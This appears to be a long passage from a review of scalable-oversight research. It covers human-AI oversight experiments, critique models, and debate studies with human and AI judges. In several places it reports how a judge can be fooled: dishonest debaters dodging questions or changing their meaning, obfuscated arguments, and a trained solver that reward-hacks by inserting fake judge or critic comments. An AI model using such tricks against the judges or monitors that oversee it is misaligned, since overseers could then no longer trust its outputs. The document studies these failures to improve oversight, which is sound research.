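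Half of the participants had first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. The planned tests found no overall benefit from this. In an unplanned analysis, these participants were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. They were also less swayed by the model in general. This is tentative evidence for debate, which relies on the same idea, but a planned test is needed to confirm it. Promising a £6 bonus for good questioning strategies made no significant difference.

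In the first study, participants spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and were not allowed to look anything up. In the second, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of them also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. People with the list got 73% right, and people without it got 74%. Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and got 73%. Once again, people would have done slightly better by copying the model, which would also have spared them up to 16 hours of research each.

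The research also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when that answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants who confirmed one claim in the explanation may have taken this as support for the conclusion. The last 39 participants could earn $15 for each correct answer, but they showed the same tendency.

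A better list might have helped, since experts thought that only about 40% of its entries were likely to guide a non-expert well. The group of ten is too small for a firm comparison, and its scores varied widely. Two members scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Bowman and colleagues had also found two unusually able people among ten, so results from small groups may depend heavily on who is in them.

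These disappointing scores are fairly typical of research on people working with AI. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when the people were better than the AI, but it usually did worse than the AI when the AI was better, which is the situation scalable oversight is mostly concerned with.

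GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now old, and it is hard to say how a current model would change the results. It would probably give better explanations, but its mistakes would also be rarer and harder for a non-expert to spot.

### Giving people criticisms instead of answers

In a chat, the person has to work out where the model might be wrong. Some researchers have instead trained models to point out possible flaws, which the person then accepts or rejects. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues tried this at OpenAI a few months before Bowman's experiment, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They asked people to find flaws in summaries and showed some of the people eight criticisms from a model. Those who saw the criticisms reported about 50% more flaws.

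That increase could have come from people accepting bad criticisms. To check, Saunders and colleagues had some writers plant a misleading flaw in their summaries, so that the writers could provide the correct answer. Readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged a similar share of the reported flaws to be valid in both cases (71% with help and 73% without), so the help had not made people noticeably less careful.

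Most of the flaws that people reported with help came directly from the model, so it is hard to tell how much the people added. Even the larger models seemed able to recognise that some answers were flawed without being able to explain why, so a supervisor who relies on their criticisms would miss those problems.

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared how well people, a model, and people working with the model reviewed computer code. They paid programmers to insert bugs into code from ChatGPT, and used reviews of this code to train a model called CriticGPT. CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code.

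When reviewing code with naturally occurring bugs, people who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone. These reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints. People often deleted the model's comments and less often added new ones. This is better evidence of supervision than a higher score on exam questions, because a reviewer who deletes a false comment has examined a specific claim and rejected it. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on these reviews would produce a model that writes better code, an experiment they considered ideal but too expensive.

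Jain and colleagues also tested several kinds of help on the 280 sentences their AI was least sure about. Individual people judged 69.3% of these correctly without help. The score rose to 73.3% when they could see the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, but not its reasoning or verdict. This help improved their accuracy when the AI's verdict was right and did not reduce it when the verdict was wrong. People who also saw the reasoning and verdict did even better when the AI was right, but worse than unaided people when it was wrong, so they had no significant advantage overall. Showing people two opposing arguments from the AI, as in a one-round debate, had no significant effect.

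When Jain and colleagues used the majority votes of people with the quotations for these sentences, accuracy on the full set rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. The AI's work helped people reach better judgments, and the result beat the AI alone. In a later round, however, people from the same pool had become better at the task and judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. Anyone who copied the earlier design for a new task would need to find out again which kind of help worked, and keep checking as the people improved.

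## Debate studies with human judges

In most sandwiching experiments, a non-expert has to find the weak points in an AI's answer herself. Debate gives that job to an opponent who knows as much as the AI. The proposal by Irving and colleagues depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

The claim concerns debaters who play as well as possible. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would bring both debaters to a Nash equilibrium, where neither could win more often by changing only its own strategy, and that both would then tell the truth. An experiment with particular debaters tests only whether honesty beats the lies those debaters think of. If judges reach the right answer, the reason may be that lying is hard in debate or that these debaters were bad at it.

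Irving and colleagues tried debate informally with photographs of a cat or a dog that the debaters could see and the judge could not. One debater told the truth, the other lied, and each could reveal one pixel. If the honest debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, her opponent might reply that it is a blade of grass. She can then point out that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. Each new lie has to fit more facts, until the debaters disagree about a single pixel that she can reveal. Irving and colleagues found lying extremely difficult once the players knew the game, but they left formal tests for later. They also worried that people might accept whatever they already believed, and suggested taking a majority vote of several judges.

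### Physics questions at OpenAI

More demanding tests began at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates between people about short, tricky physics questions. One question was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts (it stays the same). One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a worse one.

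The team first planned to show transcripts to crowd workers and compare their accuracy with how they did before any help and after reading a single explanation. The team dropped this plan, partly because crowd workers rushed. But the debates still failed to work reliably with able, motivated judges who questioned the debaters and spent about an hour on the task. The team then replaced the statistical comparison with the target that judges should pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

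Much of what the team learned was about how dishonest debaters win. They could ignore awkward questions, pretend not to understand them, or change the subject by asking new ones. The team responded by making the debaters choose one disputed claim, argue about it, then choose a disputed part of the new argument, and so on. The judge then decided only the last, narrow dispute. This exposed another trick. Debaters had 250 characters to state unfamiliar ideas, so a dishonest debater could later claim to have meant whatever was convenient.

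The team responded with cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copy does not know what has happened since, so a liar who keeps changing his meaning will contradict himself. Human debaters can approximate this by playing in teams of two. Cross-examination seemed to help, but the team still had no way to handle arguments too long for either debater to check.

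These debates are evidence against a simple version of the claim, since honesty had no dependable advantage in free discussion. But they are a harsh test, because the team looked for questions on which debate should work but did not, to learn what to fix.

### Arguments about a story the judge can read

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) returned to statistical comparisons in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. Fourteen experienced writers read stories from QuALITY, the question set Bowman's team also used. They wrote short arguments for either the correct answer or a tempting wrong one, supported each with up to three quotations, and earned a bonus whenever a judge chose the answer they had argued for.

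The 194 judges worked online and had 90 seconds to choose between the two answers. They could always look at the story. In some rounds they also saw the quotations, and in others they saw both the quotations and the arguments. Judges were most accurate when they saw the quotations without the arguments. A quarter of those who answered a follow-up survey said they mistrusted the arguments.

The writers had produced their arguments independently, so none had rebutted another's. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), by much the same team, added a round of counter-arguments. The judges were the better-performing half of 32 people who had done a trial task. They had up to five minutes per judgment, could again look at the story, and could decline to answer.

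With only the story and quotations, these 16 judges were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. When they also had the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. When the researchers rewarded caution more strongly, the judges were right 66.7% of the time without the arguments and 64.7% with them. None of the differences was statistically significant. Two readers who scored a sample of the arguments gave them more than 7 out of 10 on average, so bad writing is not an obvious explanation for the results. The readers also rated the arguments for correct answers more highly, so the truth seemed easier to argue for, but this did not make the judges more accurate.

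### Hiding the story

The first clear success used the same question set, but the judges could not read the story themselves. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could quote short passages, which the screen marked as genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered her score. By the end of a debate, she had seen an average of 3.5% of the story.

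Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, in which a single adviser argued for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). In 91% of debates, judges started out nearly undecided, giving each answer a 45% to 55% chance of being right.

The errors fit the theory behind debate fairly well. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get decisive evidence out of the consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. In 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence that a more skilled debater might have found.

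The comparison has weaknesses. Debates began in February 2023 but consultancies didn't begin until June, and the group of debaters changed in between. The significance test also treats every session as independent, although the same people judged many sessions and several questions came from each story. The researchers ran extra checks for these problems, but the p-value of 0.04 is so close to the usual 0.05 threshold that even a small error could change whether the result is significant.

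Debates between two copies of GPT-4 gave no advantage over consultancies. Judges were right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much as the human debaters and often repeated itself. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right more often when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%), perhaps because its false arguments were easy to recognize.

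Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got a positive result with AI debaters a few months later. They used a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, to write 16 versions of each argument. A model that could not see the story then picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. Software checked every quotation against the story, and judges knew to trust only those that matched. The researchers recruited 30 judges and kept 21, choosing them for agreement with one another and good explanations rather than for right answers. The test phase produced 953 judgments.

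Human judges scored 60% with only the question and the two answers, 78% after assigned consultancy and 88% after debate. They did equally well whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. The 88% is close to the 89% that earlier readers with full access to the story scored on a similar set of questions. However, Khan and colleagues had removed the questions those readers disagreed about, so readers with the full story would probably score higher than 89% on the remaining ones. The stronger model, the selection of arguments and the better instructions could each explain why these AI debaters succeeded where the earlier ones failed.

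Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to debates with verifiable evidence. If judges cannot trust the quotations, a debater defending a wrong answer can invent a story in which that answer is correct, and the judge cannot tell that it is false.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges who have never heard of the characters in a story have no stake in the answer, so these experiments could not test the worry about prior beliefs. For this reason, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used claims about COVID-19, such as that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks. Half of their 68 judges had mainstream views on the pandemic and half had sceptical views. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite reference sources. The judges answered before and after three rounds of debate or assigned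 consultancy.

Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over 448 consultancies, it slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges ended at 71.1% after debate and 55.9% after consultancy, and about half of that gap exists because consultancy made them worse. For sceptical judges, the final scores were 69.0% and 64.3%. (The paper gives p = 0.2 for this smaller gap in its main text and p < 0.01 in a figure caption. With about 220 sessions on each side, the first is far more plausible.)

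When a lone consultant argued for a falsehood against a judge who had started with the right answer, the judge gave up that answer in about half of the 140 sessions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports a related result from one-to-one conversations with AI systems. When people were unsure of their first answer, the systems were equally persuasive for true and false positions. False positions were less persuasive only with people who were already confident of the truth.

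Unsure judges therefore most need an opponent who can answer the adviser, and they benefited most from debate in Rahman's study. Among judges who began with low confidence, 76.7% finished with the right answer after debate, compared with 56.4% after consultancy. This fits the original claim, because these judges were right more often when someone could argue against the adviser.

### Starting with as many wrong judges as right ones

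The newest human study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tests the same idea on less familiar subjects. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft, bioprinted organs and images of black holes. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and then gave up. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for three rounds, with no hidden document for either to quote from.

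The study collected 507 judgments across five conditions, and each participant saw only one debate or consultancy. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). With an assigned consultant, accuracy showed no real change (51.3% to 48.8%), but the judges became more confident.

These numbers depend on how Carro and colleagues chose their judges. They first asked people about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft have ever existed, then formed groups in which about half held the true belief and half the false one. Someone with the false general belief tends to choose the false specific statement, so initial accuracy is near 50%. This makes it easier to tell learning from prior knowledge and lets researchers see whether a debate misleads people who were initially right.

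But the balance between judges who start out right and wrong also affects the size and even the direction of the result. Suppose a debate corrects 40% of the judges who start out wrong and misleads 20% of those who start out right. If 50 of 100 judges start out right, the debate corrects 20 and misleads 10, so accuracy rises from 50% to 60%. If 80 start out right, it corrects 8 and misleads 16, so accuracy falls from 80% to 72%. The gain that Carro and colleagues measured therefore applies to a population as divided as theirs. For the same reason, their 57.6% does not mean their debates were worse than Khan's, which ended at 88%.

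The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group and below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If all 92 had ignored the debate and guessed again, about 46 would have been right, so a return from an unlucky start could account for up to half of the rise. The 95% confidence interval for the final score runs from about 47% to 67%, which includes 50%. The evidence that debate helped these judges is real but weaker than the 16-point rise suggests.

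Carro and colleagues also tested whether a debate on one question would help with another question on the same topic. For example, a judge might read the debate about the 1970s and then decide whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy in this group was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. The paper's introduction says that the benefit transfers, but the p-value, corrected for the number of tests, is 1.0, and the 95% interval runs from 49% to 67%. Some transfer is possible, but the study provides no good evidence of it.

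The paper also notes that the transfer group finished within a point of the group that answered the debated question. But the interval for the difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, so groups of this size could finish this close by chance even if one had learned much more.

The best result came from weighting each judge's vote in proportion to their confidence, so that one very confident judge could outvote two less confident ones. The accuracy of these group decisions rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028), while a simple majority vote reached 62.5%. Weighting can help because confident judges were right more often. Of the judgments with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100, 74% were correct, compared with 61% of all judgments in that analysis.

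These voting figures count groups rather than people and come from a reanalysis of existing judgments, but they lend some support to the old suggestion of using several judges. Discussing the debate in small groups did not improve judges' accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. Weaker AI models judged the same debates and mostly did not improve.

### Why the results changed after 2022

| Study | What the judge could read | Comparison | Accuracy in comparison | Accuracy with debate |
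|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Whole story, for 90 seconds | Story and quotations | Highest of three conditions | No gain |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Whole story, for up to five minutes | Story and quotations | 74.8% | 72.2% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Arguments and quotations | Assigned consultancy | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | Arguments and quotations | Assigned consultancy | 78% | 88% |
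| Rahman and colleagues | Arguments citing sources | Assigned consultancy | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Arguments only | Assigned consultancy | 48.8% | 57.6% |

The change is most likely due to whether judges could read the story. In the 2022 studies, judges could check arguments they doubted against the story, and could still do fairly well if they ignored the arguments. Reading the arguments also left them less time for the story. Once the researchers hid the story, judges could learn about it only from the debaters, so debate could help far more. Jain's participants could search the web, which may be why two opposing arguments from an AI did not significantly help them.

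However, the later studies changed the comparison as well as the access. Parrish's team asked whether arguments help someone who already has the evidence, while the later teams asked whether two opposing advisers are better than one adviser who is wrong half the time. Debate could easily beat the single adviser without helping someone who already has the evidence. All four later studies found a gap of about nine or ten points, but there is a separate dispute over whether assigned consultancy is a fair baseline.

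Quotations were the part that helped in 2022, but *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* had no condition in which judges saw both sides' quotations without the arguments. Some of debate's success in that study may come from having two people with opposite motives choose what the judge reads. The amount of evidence cannot explain the gap between debate and consultancy, because consultants quoted slightly more per round than debaters did.

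The later debates also had more rounds, and their debaters were competitive speakers or AI models with carefully selected arguments. None of these studies varied only the judge's access to the text, so the explanation remains a plausible inference. Rahman's and Carro's results suggest that a hidden story is not necessary, as long as the debaters know things the judge does not.

Irving and colleagues had proposed hiding information from the judge as a stand-in for a more capable AI, so that the debaters' advantage is knowing more rather than thinking better. This affects the claim about lying, because a false statement about a story usually conflicts with some sentence in it, and an honest debater who has read the story can find and quote that sentence. The physics debates at OpenAI were harder partly because the debaters had nothing comparable to quote.

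### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a problem that those physics debates left unsolved. An obfuscated argument is a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false, but can say only that any particular step has a small chance of being wrong.

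Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large number that is extremely hard to factor. The debaters disagree about whether it is a product of smaller primes. The honest debater uses a standard test that proves it is, without finding the primes. Her opponent picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one of these claims must be false. But if the honest debater could always tell which, she could keep narrowing the range until she found a factor, and widely used encryption relies on factoring such numbers being too hard.

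The judge cannot tell who is right by checking a few steps. Suppose the liar divides his argument into a million claims about small ranges of numbers, and only one is false. A judge who checks a thousand claims at random will find the false one in about one debate out of a thousand. The honest debater can say that the liar's argument must contain a mistake somewhere, without knowing where, but the liar can say the same about the honest proof.

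Barnes and Christiano call this example simplistic because a judge might well notice that the two arguments look very different. They were more troubled by the physics questions, because they thought that for every one they could build an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one. The liar starts with a plausible sub-claim that has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that it supports his answer, then defends it with further sub-claims of the same kind. After many repetitions he has probably assumed several substantial falsehoods, but he doesn't know which they are either.

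The prime-counting game that Irving and colleagues used as a model avoids this problem only because it gives Bob unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a calculation that is short for an AI may be impossibly long in a form that people can check, so a debate has to follow one path through it instead of spelling everything out. Choosing the right path requires someone who knows where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only for arguments that are fairly short or robust enough to survive a few errors, and they thought many important decisions could not be justified that way.

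Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in 2025 with a protocol called prover-estimator debate. According to a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, they wanted to remove an unfair difference in effort, since a dishonest debater can easily set a problem that the honest one cannot feasibly solve. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability of being true rather than having to find the false one. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

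If an obfuscated argument depends on 100 steps all being true, the estimator can give each step a 99% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that they are all true is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37%, so the argument no longer establishes its conclusion. A dishonest prover who doesn't know where the flaw is cannot show that any particular estimate is mistaken, so the honest side wins without finding the flaw.

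The same move works against an honest prover, whose 100 steps may all be true. If an estimator takes 1% off its estimate for each step, a sound argument looks doubtful, and each error is too small to be worth challenging. The protocol therefore assumes stability: the honest prover can find an argument whose conclusion does not depend on such small differences. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds on the same assumption in outlining how a company might argue that an AI trained through debate would not sabotage the company's research. An argument with several independent lines of evidence could be stable, but a long chain of essential steps would not be. The honest arguments in the physics debates were often closer to a chain, and judges sometimes needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to reach the right verdict.

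## Debate with AI judges and debate used in training

Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgments from people for their debate study. Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models in place of human judges, so their 2024 study involved about five million model calls. Using AI judges was cheaper and let them try variations faster, so they could test six protocols and four judges on nine sets of questions. AI judges also make an experiment easier to repeat, because a model stays the same until someone changes it, while people improve with practice, as Jain's participants did.

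Training gives researchers a stronger reason to use AI judges. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, which requires a verdict on every attempt a system makes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a post about an experiment at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out that one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. People cannot judge such attempts quickly enough. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current AI systems to reward the next generation, while people design the rules of the debates and audit the results.

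Studies with human judges test whether people can recognise the better argument, while studies with AI judges test whether a less capable model can supervise a more capable one, and their results may not carry over to people. The debates that Carro and colleagues staged made human judges more accurate but mostly failed to help weaker AI models. AI judges also have their own faults. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was wrong half the time. But if developers use AI judges in training, the AI judge is no longer a substitute for a person, so its faults matter rather than those of a human judge.

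### Judges who can see everything

Kenton and colleagues tested whether debate still helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters but less ability. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from Gemma 7B, a small open model from Google, to Gemini 1.5 Pro. On extractive tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. Closed tasks covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and had no article. A multimodal task used college-level questions with images that both the debaters and the judge could see.

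Debate beat assigned consultancy on all three types of task, but it did not consistently beat direct answering. On extractive tasks, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but all the judges did better when they read the article. On closed tasks, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate (p = 0.037) and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging debates between copies of itself, did worse with debate than alone. Debate made no significant difference on the questions with images.

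Kenton and colleagues thought a clear win over direct answering would have been strong evidence for debate, but they did not find one on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge. They remained optimistic, partly because developers train models to answer questions far more than to judge debates. They also found that debate had an advantage over consultancy when the stronger model chose which answer to argue for. In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also more of the right ones.

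Cutting the debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference. This is slightly worrying for the original proposal, because debaters who speak only once, and at the same time, cannot refute each other.

### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) revisited the problem with newer models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their version, a proposer model writes a solution and a critic model decides whether to agree with it. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and marks the solution right or wrong. The baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test.

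Their measure, macro-F1, penalises judges who accept everything. It averages two scores, one for identifying right solutions and one for identifying wrong ones. Each score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are correct, and R is the share of solutions of that kind that the judge identifies. If 60.8% of solutions are right, a judge who accepts them all is 60.8% accurate but scores about 0.756 on right solutions and 0 on wrong ones, which gives a macro-F1 of 0.378.

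Elasky and colleagues also reviewed judges' correct verdicts for signs that the judge had checked the solution directly. The last two columns show how often it had.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (macro-F1 points) | Checked, with consultancy | Checked, with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
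| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Only the gains in the first three rows are statistically significant. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen models fell to 7.3 points. In all three successful pairings, judges accepted fewer wrong solutions without rejecting noticeably more right ones. This is useful for training because rewarding wrong solutions teaches the model to produce more of them.

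Elasky and colleagues hypothesise that debate helps if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and if the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. All the critics were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that advantage does not predict where debate works. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking once a critic had spoken. Because both conditions failed in the same two pairings, the experiment cannot show whether each is necessary.

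Their later update casts doubt on how much the checking achieved. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that the larger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. They conclude that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" the critic, though harder problems may account for part of the fall. In the original results, the judges in successful pairings also scored within three points of their critics, which suggests that a judge could go through the steps of checking a solution and still adopt the critic's conclusion.

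If so, a developer could get almost the same labels by asking the critic directly. That may be good enough when the critic has no incentive to lie, and this one had none because it wasn't trained to win. One commenter on the update called the design a "scaffolded grader" and argued that oversight research should test the adversarial case. The commenter also worried that macro-F1 might favour debate. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, showing gains of about 11 points for the Opus and Gemini pairings and 7.6 for the larger Qwen models on programming.

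The update also added mathematics problems, on which the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 after debate, 0.682 after consultancy, and 0.750 when it saw the solution with no further argument. Debate's advantage over consultancy therefore came from avoiding the harm done by a consultant's advocacy. Rebuttals added little on programming and puzzles. In the successful pairings, judges who read only the critic's first statement gave the same verdict as those who read a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

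### Advisers who try to agree

If weak judges mostly follow stronger models, having the stronger models resolve their disagreements first might help. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. Two advisers start with different answers and look for the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or after five rounds, and the judge reads the discussion. For example, two advisers might recommend different doses of a drug because one has mistaken pounds for kilograms. That adviser can admit the mistake, whereas in a debate it would have to keep defending its dose.

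The researchers used 620 questions from three expert-level tests, choosing questions on which exactly one adviser was initially right. Judges scored 19.6% alone, 49.2% after debate, 57.0% after reading arguments from two advisers who had not seen each other's work, and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. The advantage of disagreement resolution over debate depended on the judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, it beat debate by an average of 6.3 points when the judge was weakest, but did worse than debate by 3.7 and 2.8 points at the two stronger levels of judge.

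The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted their agreed answer in 605 cases out of 607. This gives little sign that it verified anything, although Jiang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge finds it easier to verify an agreed answer than to settle a sophisticated dispute. The judge's accuracy was therefore almost entirely the advisers', which would explain why a more able judge gained nothing. Always believing the better adviser in each pair would have given 64.6% accuracy, though a judge would not know in advance which one that was. The method also assumes that the advisers are honest. If one had talked the other into a falsehood, this judge would almost certainly have accepted it.

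### Early attempts to train debaters

In all of these experiments, researchers prompted existing models to debate or advise. Models trained to win might be more informative or more deceptive. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that prompting was only a proxy for such training. Their debaters had also already been trained to be honest, which may have made them bad at deceiving.

An attempt to train debaters in 2023 did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues got the first clear improvement a year later. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to debate reading questions about stories that the judge could not see. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had adjusted using verdicts from earlier debate studies. At each turn, the debater wrote two speeches, and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from each. Without using the correct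 answers, they then trained the debater to favor the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side.

The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the same model before this stage of training. Training a lone consultant to persuade the judge did not produce a similar gain. The debaters learned to quote almost twice as many words from the story, while the consultant learned to quote less and repeat itself. The debaters' methods also worked well on a judge they had not trained with, which suggests they had learned more than the quirks of one model.

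The debaters' replies to each other seemed to contribute little. Judges were right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading arguments from two consultants who had never seen each other's. Judges benefited from hearing both sides, but Irving and colleagues had expected the main benefit to come from refutation.

### Training a solver against a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) describe a larger experiment in a paper with the same title as the post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the rewards. The team trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level but soon overtook it.

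Each round of training works as follows:

1. The model acts as solver. It reasons privately, then writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as critic. It reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. Nobody updates the judge during training.
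4. The solver's reward, r, is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes go to the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
5. Training makes the responses with higher rewards more likely in both roles.

The researchers used the true answers only to measure progress, except for the ceiling, where they rewarded a solver according to those answers. For the baseline, they trained a solver with the same judge and no critic.

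Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% in the baseline, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with true answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap. After the peak, the baseline solver's accuracy fell as its rewards kept rising, while the debate solver's accuracy held roughly steady. This difference matters because, on a task without an answer key, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

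To track the judge's reliability, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth. Let TP and TN be the numbers of right solutions accepted and wrong ones rejected, and FP and FN the numbers of wrong ones accepted and right ones rejected. The coefficient is then

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

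Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is about 0.63. If the solver then becomes more convincing but no more accurate, the judge might accept 69 of the right solutions and 25 of the wrong ones. The solver's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94, but the coefficient falls to about 0.29. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily in the baseline and stayed stable for much longer with debate.

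The baseline solver learned crude tricks, such as inserting fake comments attributed to the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its responses. Meanwhile, the judge's written reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The solver trained with a critic did not develop these tricks, though it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

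The comparison calls for some caution because the two-point difference in peak accuracy comes from three baseline runs and four debate runs. The paper reports a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledges that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. Debate training also used a learning rate four times lower than the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Slower training might delay reward hacking even without a critic, though it would not obviously explain the higher peak. A slower baseline would have been a useful check, but the three baseline runs differed only in their random seeds.

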